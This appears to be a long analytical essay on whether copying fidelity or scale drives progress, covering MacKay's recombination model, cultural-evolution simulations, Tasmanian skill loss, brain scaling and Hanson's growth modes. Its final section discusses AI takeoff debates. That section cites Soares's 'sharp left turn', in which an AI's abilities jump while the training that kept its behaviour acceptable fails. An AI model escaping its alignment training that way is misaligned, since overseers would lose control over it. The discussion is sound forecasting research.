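Eigen's formula gives the amount of information that selection can maintain, but not how fast selection can add it. Selection is usually thought to add information very slowly. If half of all offspring die before they reproduce, survival provides one bit of information per generation, equivalent to the answer to one yes-or-no question. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) gives a general limit of log₂(m/2) bits per generation, where m is the average number of offspring per pair. Four offspring allow one bit and sixteen allow three, whether or not reproduction is sexual.

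In 1999, the physicist David MacKay concluded that a population can gain information much faster when parents mix their genes (recombination) than through mutation alone. In his model, a genome has G positions, each with a good or a bad version of a gene, and an individual's fitness is the number of good versions. The population doubles in each generation, and only the fitter half survives to reproduce. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, compared with around √G bits when there is also recombination.

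If a genome has 100 million positions filled at random, the average individual has the good version at 50 million of them, and individuals typically differ from that average by about 5,000. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.8 of this typical difference, so the population gains 4,000 good versions in one generation. An asexual population could do this too at first, but the descendants of its fittest members would soon take over, leaving almost no differences for selection to act on until new mutations appeared. With sex, two parents with good versions in different places can have a child with more of them than either parent, so mixing keeps producing individuals who are well above average. Replacing all 50 million bad versions takes tens of thousands of generations with recombination, compared with about 50 million at one bit per generation.

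Both populations have the same number of individuals and the same number of deaths, so the whole difference comes from how they pass on their genes. This is the clearest support in any of these models for the rate reading of the claim, which says that modes of transmission set the pace of progress. But the benefit also depends on another kind of scale, the size of the genome. With 100 positions instead of 100 million, the first gain would be about 4 bits, only a few times the asexual rate.

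Mixing also increases how much information can survive mutation. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the maximum number of maintainable genes as about 1/μ without sex, where μ is the mutation rate per gene, and up to 1/μ² with free recombination. If one gene in a thousand mutates, those limits are about a thousand genes and up to a million. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first argues for a speed limit of one bit per generation in mammals and a ceiling that scales as 1/μ. But the essay also reports a simulation by Wei Dai in which the ceiling scaled as 1/μ², as in the formula for sexual populations.

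Worden rejects MacKay's result because it assumes that the effects of genes add up. In a chain of chemical reactions, each step needs a working enzyme, so Worden argues that fitness is at least a product of the separate contributions. But survival in MacKay's model depends only on fitness rank, so if every bad version cut fitness by the same percentage, the same individuals would survive. Worden's objection is stronger for eyes and brains, where many parts are useless unless they fit together. Mixing can break up a working combination as easily as it creates one, so √G is probably too optimistic for such organs.

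The two limits also use different measures of information, and a limit in bits per generation means little unless we know which measure it uses. MacKay counts good gene versions, while Worden counts information that shows in an organism's traits. A species that goes from an even mixture of blue and brown eyes to all blue gains one bit on Worden's measure. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck, 2025) proposes another measure, based on how much we can learn about organisms from their environments, and vice versa.

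### From genes to skills

Human knowledge can also accumulate or decay, depending on how well people copy one another. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated this with a group that started with two simple cultural traits, such as techniques or tools. At each step, the group invented a trait from scratch, combined two traits, modified one, or lost one. Less useful traits were more likely to disappear. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and Lewis and Laland varied the probability of each event.

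Culture became cumulative only when the probability of loss was 0.5 or lower, and there was a large jump between 0.5 and 0.4. This is partly arithmetic, because the four probabilities in the main runs add up to 1. At a loss rate of 0.5, the group gains and loses traits equally often. At 0.4, it gains a net average of 0.2 traits per step, or about 1,000 over a full run. Lowering the loss rate in these runs also makes creation more frequent, which exaggerates the effect of loss. Lewis and Laland therefore ran a second set of simulations in which the rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most.

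They also combined the number, complexity and usefulness of traits into a single score. Taken separately, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in this score and the rate of combination explained 30%. Invention from scratch had no significant effect. Once losses were low, though, the kind of creativity made a large difference. Two examples had the same loss rate of 0.4, and in both, events became more frequent as traits accumulated. Growth was exponential when combination and modification produced most new traits, but it levelled off when half of the new traits were invented from scratch.

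These simulations use the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity. An earlier model found that a trait's lifetime grows exponentially with copying accuracy, so if individuals copy each other slightly more accurately, the whole group can lose far fewer traits. Simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* also found a threshold, at about 85% fidelity if social learning was already widespread and close to 100% if it was not. Nobody had measured typical fidelity in different species when Lewis and Laland wrote, so we can't tell from these models where real animals stand.

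### Why might a small population lose skills?

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, tried to explain why Tasmanians had such simple technology when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The archaeological record also suggests that Tasmanians had lost skills. At one site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago, and bone tools later disappeared.

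In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

change = −a + b · (0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves if N, the number of people who learn from one another, is greater than e^(a/b − 0.577), and declines if it is smaller. Here a measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, b measures how much copies vary, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. A larger group helps because its best member is likely to be further above average.

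A hard skill with a = 8 and b = 1 needs about 1,700 learners to avoid decline. With 4,000 learners, skill rises by 0.87 per generation, and with 1,000 it falls by 0.52. An easier skill with a = 6 improves in both cases, though more slowly in the smaller group. This matches the pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools improved somewhat while more complicated equipment vanished. Henrich estimated that about 800 to 1,000 of the 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact would have been learning any one skill.

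Variation in copying helps in this model because selection needs some copies that are better than the original. Perfect copying would make both a and b zero, and skill would never change. Henrich also considered what happens if people sometimes copy their parents. If they do so 70% of the time, skill changes at only 30% of the speed, but the population needed for improvement stays the same.

Other archaeologists had explained the losses as sensible choices, for instance because grease protected people from the cold better than clothing. Henrich replied that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is also cold and maritime, wore sewn capes, fished with nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. Skills could also have been lost by chance in a small population, but Henrich argued that this would not explain why the most complex skills were lost or why people didn't reinvent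 them later.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) argues that Henrich's model and a related one link population to culture only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Henrich's predictions do depend heavily on the assumption that everyone can find and copy the best person. If each learner can compare only 50 people, ln 50 replaces ln N in the equation, and population growth beyond 50 has little effect.

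The model is also hard to test, because Henrich had no measurements of a or b for real skills. We could make the equation fit almost any lost technology by choosing the values afterwards. It is even uncertain whether Tasmanians lost fishing, because the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals they butchered, although Henrich points out that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop.

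Laboratory experiments support the general direction of both models. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, successive groups of participants are more likely to improve on earlier work when they can use teaching or language, and when groups are larger or only partly connected. These experiments involve tasks such as making paper airplanes and baskets, so they are weak evidence about what happened to a whole society over thousands of years.

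### Better copying or more people?

The models give different roles to transmission and scale:

| Model | What better transmission does | Where scale enters |
|---|---|---|
| Retention with fixed discoveries | Raises the ceiling | More people make more discoveries |
| Retention with discoveries that build on knowledge | Removes the ceiling once f + g exceeds 1 | More people may raise r or g |
| Eigen | Raises the length beyond which a genome decays | Nowhere, since the model assumes a very large population |
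| MacKay | Raises the rate, and with it the amount that survives mutation | The benefit grows with genome size |
| Lewis and Laland | Lets gains overtake losses at a threshold | Outside the simulation, though larger populations lose fewer traits |
| Henrich | Lowers the population needed for progress and speeds up improvement | Through ln N |

Crossing a threshold in these equations need not produce a jump. In Henrich's model, the gain is close to zero near the threshold, so a group 10% larger than the minimum improves by only about 0.1 · b per generation. In Eigen's model, better copying allows a longer genome, but useful sequences still have to evolve to fill it.

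Henrich's equation also shows how much a gain in fidelity is worth in population. With b = 1, a skill with a typical shortfall of a = 9 needs about 4,550 learners, and one with a = 7 needs about 620. Reducing the shortfall by 22% therefore has the same effect as multiplying the population by more than seven. Scale helps more in the retention model, where multiplying the population by ten also multiplies the ceiling by ten. In Henrich's model, the same increase adds only 2.3 · b to the change per generation, whatever the starting population.

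N itself is harder to classify as scale or transmission. If ten isolated groups of 100 begin to learn from one another, N rises from 100 to 1,000 even though the total population stays the same. This is a new mode of transmission, because information now reaches people it could not reach before, but in the equation it has the same effect as a tenfold increase in population. In Tasmania, the rising sea changed both scale and transmission by halving the available land and cutting the islanders off from the mainlanders they could once learn from.

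## Did humans pull ahead through bigger brains, culture or wider sharing?

Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago. Since then the human brain has roughly tripled in size, people have become much better at learning from one another, and the groups that share knowledge have grown from small bands to most of the world. A bigger brain is a form of scale, learning from others is a way of passing on information, and wider sharing is partly both, as in Tasmania.

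### An enlarged primate brain

Elephants and many whales have larger brains than humans, so biologists long assumed that the human brain was built in an exceptional way, or that what mattered was brain size relative to the body. Herculano-Houzel (2009) argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the human brain is simply a large primate brain. Her laboratory had developed a way to count cells by turning brain tissue into a suspension of loose nuclei, so that uneven neuron density would not distort the count.

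The counts showed that the relationship between brain mass and number of neurons differs between groups of mammals. In rodents, neurons get larger as they become more numerous, and brain mass rises as the number of neurons to the power of 1.55. Having ten times as many neurons therefore makes a rodent's brain 35 times as heavy. In primates the exponent is about 1.06, so the same increase makes the brain only 11 times as heavy. The table shows what each relationship predicts for a brain of 1.5 kilograms, the average in the human sample.

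| | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Actual human count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |

Chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, so humans have about three times as many. It also matters where the neurons are. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex has about a third as many neurons as the human cortex.

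The human neuron counts come from very few brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that 86 billion is the average of four men, and that another group, using the same method on five elderly women, found an average of 67 billion. The women's brains were lighter, at about 1.29 kilograms, a weight for which the primate rule predicts roughly 81 billion neurons and the rodent rule roughly 11 billion. Even the lower count puts humans much closer to other primates than to rodents, though the fit is less neat than it first appeared.

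Some regions of the human brain may also have grown disproportionately. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old measurement in which the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. Herculano-Houzel cites newer measurements that contradict the idea that the human prefrontal cortex is disproportionately large.

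We can't tell from neuron counts how much ability each extra neuron adds. Herculano-Houzel conjectures that because neurons work in combination, ability may rise much faster than their number and may even cross thresholds, but she did not measure this. If she is right, tripling an already large brain could look like a jump in ability, and scale alone would have produced the jump to human intelligence.

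### Can more capacity make a difference in kind?

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, propose that evolution raised information capacity across the whole human mind, and that this led to language, complex tools and reasoning about other people's thoughts. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory and attention.

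A small increase in memory could let a learner discover a whole class of rules. If a learner sees the sequence ABAB but can hold only three items in memory, it has either ABA or BAB, and neither contains a complete repetition. With room for a fourth item, it can discover the rule "repeat AB" and apply it to longer sequences. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts. Cantlon and Piantadosi explored the effect of memory limits with a model that looks for the shortest program able to generate a sequence. For sequences of up to four or five items, there was generally no program shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them.

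Humans learn faster than chimpanzees and monkeys even on tasks that have little to do with language or social life. One task is to find the odd one out among three wooden objects. Chimpanzees reached 90% accuracy after about 2,200 trials and monkeys after about 3,500, while children aged three to five needed about 200. Monkeys' memories also fade roughly three times as fast as humans'.

Another study compared a bonobo and a child who had both learned to use a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. The bonobo understood far more than it could produce and used word order to work out meaning, but it struggled with requests that were long or named two objects. Human teaching was therefore not enough to give it human language. Cantlon and Piantadosi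 argue that learning from others is especially demanding because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace.

These comparisons don't fully isolate capacity. A five-year-old has already had years of language and instruction, which also speed up learning. After a year of practice, chimpanzees performed within the human range at remembering the positions of five numerals flashed on a screen. With six numerals, though, their accuracy was 65%, compared with 80% for humans. Cantlon and Piantadosi also acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly. Without an independent measure, it is easy to attribute any difference between species to capacity.

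### What can toddlers do that apes can't?

If humans simply had more general intelligence, they should outperform apes by a similar margin on all kinds of problems. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). Children that age can talk, but schooling and reading have not yet shaped their thinking. Each participant spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social, such as following a person's gaze or solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

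The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans 59%. Chimpanzees beat the children at some physical tasks, including the one with the stick. On the social trials, the children scored about 74% and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. Children of this age already have roughly their full number of neurons, about three times as many as a chimpanzee, yet they did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical trials overall.

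The experiment favoured the children in some ways. A human tested every participant, so the apes had to interpret another species' gestures, and the children had a parent in the room. The ages are also hard to compare, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their mental development ahead of them. Cantlon and Piantadosi think the decisive rise in children's capacity comes between three and five, after the age Herrmann and colleagues tested.

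They also cite an experiment with a three-stage puzzle box. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one or two stages from others, but only children copied all three. Part of the social gap may therefore come from how much a learner can take in at once. This explanation fits Herrmann and colleagues' communication tasks less well, because using a person's cues to find a hidden reward puts little strain on memory.

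### What happens to people without the right knowledge?

Comparing groups of humans holds brain size roughly constant. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long found enough to eat. The explorers ate a local fern called nardoo without preparing it properly, and grew weaker even though they ate a lot of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Henrich uses cases like this to argue that people survive on knowledge they could not have worked out alone. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the idea as a shared "cultural brain".

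The explorers and the bonobo are a rough version of the four-way test that would separate the effects of scale from those of transmission. The bonobo had a smaller brain and years of human teaching, but its language stayed at the level of a toddler's. Burke and Wills had large brains but lacked local knowledge, and died, while the Yandruwandha had both and survived. The comparison probably understates how much culture contributed, because even the explorers had grown up with a great deal of it.

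People can also use knowledge without understanding it. Bitter manioc contains cyanide compounds, which people remove by scraping, grating and washing the root, then leaving the starch for a couple of days before cooking it. Many Central American communities add ash to maize, which releases a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra. Someone who left out an apparently pointless step might not fall ill until much later, so copying every step is safer than experimenting.

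A group can lose such knowledge. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many older members of the Polar Inuit in northwest Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They did not recover these skills until the 1860s, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them. Their brains had not changed. Besides the loss of teachers, the group's small size of fewer than 200 people may have contributed.

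Sterelny (2023), in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, doubts that exact copying is the key to cumulative culture. An expert tracker can interpret combinations of footprints that no teacher ever showed, and a toolmaker must adapt to every stone. Novices learn these skills through practice, with help from experienced people, existing tools and a language with names for the plants they need to tell apart. Sterelny also thinks explorers lacked a large volume of information, though an observant person could have discovered any single item. In that case, how much information a transmission mode can carry, and how much time and effort it takes, may matter more than how accurately it copies. Knowledge also creates new opportunities, since people who can make cord for snares can go on to make nets, bows and fitted clothes.

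Recent experiments suggest that other animals share part of this ability. One test of cumulative culture is whether animals can learn from others what they could not discover alone. In 2024, Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a two-step puzzle box, which colonies without a trained bee failed to open in up to 24 days. The researchers trained a few bees using a temporary reward after the first step, and some untrained bees then learned both steps from them. Van Leeuwen and colleagues reported a similar result the same year for chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary. None of 66 chimpanzees solved a puzzle in three months, but after the researchers trained one in each of two groups, 14 others learned it.

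A bumblebee has only about a million neurons, so this kind of learning doesn't require a large brain. But in both experiments humans supplied the innovation, and the animals only had to pass it on. Human cultures also add their own improvements, generation after generation.

### How could brains and culture drive each other?

Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues developed the Cultural Brain Hypothesis to explain how brain size and social learning could evolve together. In their simulations, an animal's brain size limits how much useful knowledge it can hold, but larger brains also carry a penalty that rises as the square of their size. In each generation, animals are born, learn alone or from others, and may move to another group. Their knowledge and the penalty for their brain size then affect whether they survive and reproduce. Natural selection changes both their brain size and how much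 they rely on each kind of learning.

A simplified example shows how this can create a feedback loop. Suppose an animal can discover 4 units of knowledge alone, or spend half its time copying its parents and discover only 2. If it copies 90% of what they know, its descendants' knowledge rises from 4 units to 5.6, then to 7, and eventually approaches 20. They need larger brains to hold it all, so good copying makes larger brains worthwhile, and larger brains leave each generation with more to copy. If the animals copy only 50%, they stay at 4 units, the same as learning alone, and a larger brain would waste energy.

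In the full simulations, the runaway requires accurate copying and some ability to learn alone, since otherwise nobody would know anything worth copying. The environment must be rich enough for the benefits of extra knowledge to make up for the burden of a bigger brain. Reproduction also can't be too unequal, because if the most successful individuals have nearly all the offspring, selection strongly favours those who learn best alone. That condition fits species that form pairs better than species in which a few males father most of the young. The need for all these conditions together may explain why such a runaway is so rare.

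The model also predicts that larger brains go with larger groups and longer childhoods. Primates show these patterns, but many of the correlations are weak, and other theories also predict larger brains in species with bigger groups. The simulations show that the loop is possible, but they don't show that human ancestors went through it.

Culture may also have helped supply the energy for larger brains. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that humans have more neurons than other apes because their ancestors overcame a limit on energy. Cooking, which people learn from one another, could have helped them do this by making food easier to digest. If so, culture was partly responsible for the growth of the human brain, and bigger brains aren't a separate explanation for how humans pulled ahead.

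### Why did growth speed up after brains stopped growing?

Brain size cannot explain why progress accelerated again with farming and industry, because brains were no longer growing. *Is Reduced Visual Processing the Price of Language?* even describes them as shrinking between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, tries to describe the later accelerations with a single model. It treats two million years of world output as a sequence of growth modes, each with a constant doubling time. One version of the model adds the modes together. The other estimates from the data how sharply one mode gives way to the next.

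| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, flexible version | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed intermediate mode | 58 years | 1730 | None | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The flexible version combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

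(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the simple sum. A large a gives a sudden switch to whichever mode is bigger, and an a close to 0 gives a very gradual change. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming replaced foraging because the two competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

The predictions for industry were too high. In the flexible version, the old and new modes are equally large in 2020, so growth should be halfway between their rates. World output would double every 12.5 years, or grow by 5.7% a year. The simple sum implies 4.7%. Actual growth in the 2010s was between 3% and 4%.

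The data on foragers are much weaker. Nobody recorded world output for most of history, so Hanson relied on estimates that Brad De Long had derived from population. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson used only two population figures: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC, and about half a million sometime between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which he dated to 750,000 BC. That is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one every 220,000 years, almost exactly the doubling time in the table. Moving the second figure to either end of its range changes the result to about 180,000 or 270,000 years. Two points are also too few to show whether growth was steady or changed when people began to speak.

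### Did better sharing cause the accelerations?

In a later essay, *A History Of Foom*, Hanson tried to identify the change behind each acceleration. For early humans, he chose the ability to copy behaviour reliably, which let useful habits accumulate without genetic change. For farming, he chose long-distance trade in domesticated seeds and animals. A farmer who buys a better variety of wheat benefits from earlier breeding without learning how anyone did it.

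Hanson pointed to networks of specialists to explain the rise of industry. He argued that the first productivity gains came from farmers who ran small trials and compared results through societies and journals. Machines then made sharing even easier, because they depend less on local soil and weather, and people can use them without understanding the inventions inside them. This argument supports the rate reading of the claim.

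Hanson had already noted some evidence for this in the earlier paper. If specialist networks were a new growth mode, they should have grown quickly even when too small to affect the whole economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Hanson considered the match only weak evidence, and other fast-growing activities might fit as well.

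Economic historians have proposed other causes of the Industrial Revolution. Robert Allen argues that Britain had high wages and cheap coal, so machines that saved labour and burned fuel were profitable there before they were profitable in France or India. Other historians dispute how high British wages were. Kenneth Pomeranz considers China's Yangtze delta about as prosperous as England until the eighteenth century, and attributes England's lead to conveniently located coal and to the land and resources of the Americas. Joel Mokyr is closer to Hanson and emphasises the exchange of useful knowledge between scientists, engineers and craftsmen.

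Shared knowledge is a poor explanation for why industrial growth began in Britain, since France also had scientific societies and journals. Coal and wages explain the location better. But they explain less well why improvement continued for two centuries and spread to chemicals, electricity and medicine, or why Switzerland industrialised early with little coal. Local prices may have determined where the first machines paid for themselves, while the exchange of knowledge sustained later improvements.

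Population growth under farming also has a simpler explanation than trade in seeds. A field feeds more people than the same area of wild land, so the population would have risen even without that trade. But this alone would have raised the population only to a new limit. For it to keep growing for thousands of years, farmers needed new land or further improvements, and an improvement had a large effect only if it spread.

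Scale could also explain both accelerations. Hanson's earlier paper suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or that a larger economy gives people more chances to discover one. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer provided some evidence that size matters. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age had separated the world's populations. When Europeans reconnected them after about 1500, technology was most advanced in Eurasia and Africa, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. This is also the order of their land areas. Larger regions could support more people and therefore more inventors. Those inventors also had more people to learn from, so Kremer's comparison supports wider sharing as well as scale.

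### Do the dates match?

If new transmission modes determine the pace of progress, faster progress should follow them reasonably soon.

| Change | Approximate date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Large brains in *Homo erectus* | By 1.7 million years ago | More elaborate tools, then long periods of little change |
| Full language | Disputed | Unknown |
| Ornaments, burials and specialised tools | 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | More varied and cumulative culture |
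| Farming | From about 10,000 BC | Much faster population growth, dominant by about 5000 BC |
| Writing | About 3300 BC | No break in Hanson's growth model |
| European printing with movable type | About 1450 | Faster book production, but no break in world output until about 1730 |
| Scientific journals | 1665 | Faster growth in world output within about a century |

Most brain growth came long before rapid progress. *Homo erectus* had a brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres, three quarters of the modern size. Gabora and Smith (2018) argue in *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution* that brain volume alone cannot explain the richer culture that appeared by about 1.7 million years ago. The same general type of stone hand axe then remained in use for more than a million years.

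Gabora and Smith attribute the later burst of ornaments and specialised tools to a new ability to switch between focused reasoning and free association. When they added this ability to a simulated society, the agents' ideas improved, but only if the agents could already recall and rework their own memories. People may therefore have become more inventive rather than better at copying, but it is hard to tell which from the objects they left behind.

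Language is even harder to date. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* cites evidence that brain growth came before finely articulated speech. *Is Reduced Visual Processing the Price of Language?* argues that full language emerged much later than *Homo sapiens*, which would help explain why our species changed so slowly at first. If other evidence supported that late date, it would be good evidence that a new way of passing on information mattered. But the paper bases the date partly on the slow progress, so using it to show that language sped up progress would be circular.

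Writing is a more serious problem for the rate reading. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* compares sequences of signs made by hunter-gatherers in Central Europe with proto-cuneiform, the Mesopotamian record-keeping system that came before full writing. The older signs could carry about as much information as the earliest proto-cuneiform, though nobody knows what they meant. Still, people seem to have had the mental capacity for such a system about 35,000 years before Mesopotamian cities used one to keep accounts. After writing appeared, another five thousand years passed before the next acceleration in Hanson's model, and for most of that time few people could read.

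Printing reached many more people, but Europe's industrial revolution still came nearly three centuries later. China had printed books from carved woodblocks since at least the ninth century without an industrial revolution. Scientific journals fit the timing better. They were printed on the same kind of press as books, but brought new results within months to the people best able to test and improve them.

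## Does AI training already have what culture gave humans?

Humans and chimpanzees diverged only recently in evolutionary terms. Some forecasters take the gap in ability that has since opened as a sign that AI could also improve very suddenly. Others reply that humans pulled ahead because they found a way to keep what each generation learned, and that AI has had this advantage from the start because language models learn from the written record of human culture. If they are right, the best-known case of a jump caused by a new way of passing on information is weak evidence about whether AI will have a similar jump.

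### How human evolution entered the takeoff debate

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff in 2008. Hanson based his forecasts on the growth modes of the world economy, while Yudkowsky focused more on how one discovery leads to the next. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky described several ways steady effort can produce results that look sudden.

In a cascade, one improvement makes a different one possible. Perhaps apes that became better at predicting one another also became better at understanding themselves. That may have helped them develop language, which created politics and rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. Yudkowsky admitted that this order was a guess. Farming is a clearer example. Settled farmers traded repeatedly, and repeated trade required records of debts, which led to writing. An insight, in his sense, is a piece of knowledge that makes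 a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did.

A cycle repeats the same step. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further splits each split causes. If k is 0.9994, every chain reaction eventually dies out, after about 1,700 splits on average. In the reactor's first successful run, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Enrico Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000.

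The same thing happens in the retention model, where knowledge grows without limit once f + g passes 1. Fermi calculated in advance that the reactor would pass the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers, but nobody can make that kind of calculation for AI research. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, every discovery is different, so there is no common unit for counting how many new ones each leads to.

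AI Impacts later gave a simpler version of the argument from human evolution. Humans are vastly more successful than their close relatives, although little evolutionary time separates them. Evolution therefore seems to have had a sudden increase in returns somewhere near human intelligence, and AI research might have one too. A related argument is that if a brain three times as large made such a difference, more hardware might also bring disproportionate gains in AI.

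AI Impacts finds both versions weak. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction in the short term, and it isn't clear that early humans were much better at those than their relatives. If someone had bred apes for science and technology all along, there might have been many species with human-like abilities somewhat worse than ours. Humans may also owe their success to sharing innovations rather than to superior individual minds. The comparison of toddlers and apes gives this last objection some support, since the two-year-olds outdid the chimpanzees only on the social tasks.

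The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed the first objection further in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at accumulating culture, and even a human gains little individually from passing on knowledge that helps the whole group. Evolution could therefore fail to produce simple improvements for millions of years. AI developers always want more useful systems, so they should make such improvements early, and usefulness should rise smoothly.

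*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives only a 30% probability to the claim that developers will keep finding all the simple but powerful changes. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. If an idea works by making better use of computing power, finding it ten years late, when computers are far more powerful, would also make the jump in capability bigger. That jump would again come from both the idea and the scale.

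### Pope's argument about wasted learning

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares predicted that an AI's abilities would at some point improve sharply in many fields at once, while the training that had kept its behaviour acceptable stopped working. Soares called this the "sharp left turn" and used human evolution as the main analogy. Quintin Pope rejected the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), an essay that won first prize in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy.

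Pope describes evolution as two learning processes, one inside the other. The outer one changes a species' genes slightly in each generation. The inner one is the much faster learning that each animal's brain does during its life. But nearly everything an animal has learned disappears when it dies, so its species has to rely on the slower outer process. Culture let humans keep some of what each generation learned.

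He estimates the difference by counting updates. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.26 billion per generation, while evolution makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, that is still about 126,000 updates per generation, so culture would accumulate information roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution.

The result depends heavily on two guesses. The first is the fraction of brain updates that survive. If it were one in 100 million, culture would be only about 13 times faster. The second is that an update to a brain is worth as much as a generation of natural selection. This may be reasonable if selection adds about one bit per generation, which is the usual view. But in David MacKay's model of sexual reproduction, a population can gain around 4,000 bits in a generation. If each surviving brain update is worth one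 bit, the advantage of culture then falls from 126,000 times to about 30.

The archaeological record also fits the estimate poorly. A 100,000-fold advantage should have had visible effects fairly soon, but hand axes barely changed for more than a million years. Either early humans preserved much less than one part in 10,000, or something besides transmission limited their progress.

Pope argues that AI developers have never wasted learning on the scale that evolution did. To copy evolution, they would have to train millions of small models, delete them all, make one small change to the design and start again. Instead, they put a large share of their computation into a single model. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, so they lose the computation that went into earlier ones. But each leading model uses several times more computation than the last.

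If every model uses ten times the computation of the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest (a tenth, plus a hundredth, plus a thousandth and so on). Even a perfect way of reusing their training would add only that 11% to the newest model's computation. If computation only doubles with each model, perfect reuse would add 100%, but even then the gain would be far smaller than 100,000 times.

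Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress would speed up sharply around the time they contributed more than humans did. They could also seek new training data, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than the existing one.

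### Did culture widen a channel or start a new search?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, doubts the biology behind this argument. Animals have many ways to pass on information without changing their genes. Parents teach, offspring imitate, mothers transmit chemical signals and useful microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys already devote a lot of brain capacity to imitation. It would be surprising if evolution had produced so many ways to keep learning from being lost at death, yet left an enormous gain from doing so untouched.

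Pope answered that these channels were full. A full channel gives every generation the same head start. Suppose genes add 1 unit of information per generation and young animals can learn at most 50 units from their parents. The species has 150 units after 100 generations and 250 after 200, so it still gains only 1 unit per generation. A second species that can also keep 10 units of new learning from each generation gains 11 units per generation, and its lead grows until its channel is full.

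Kulveit was not convinced that the channels were full. He thought animals could have passed on more than they did, but that doing so wasn't worthwhile. The recent experiments with bumblebees and chimpanzees fit this view, since the animals could learn a technique that none of them had found alone. The three-stage puzzle box suggests otherwise, because only children learned to open it completely. Animals may be able to pass on many separate tricks but have little capacity for the long sequences that people build up over generations.

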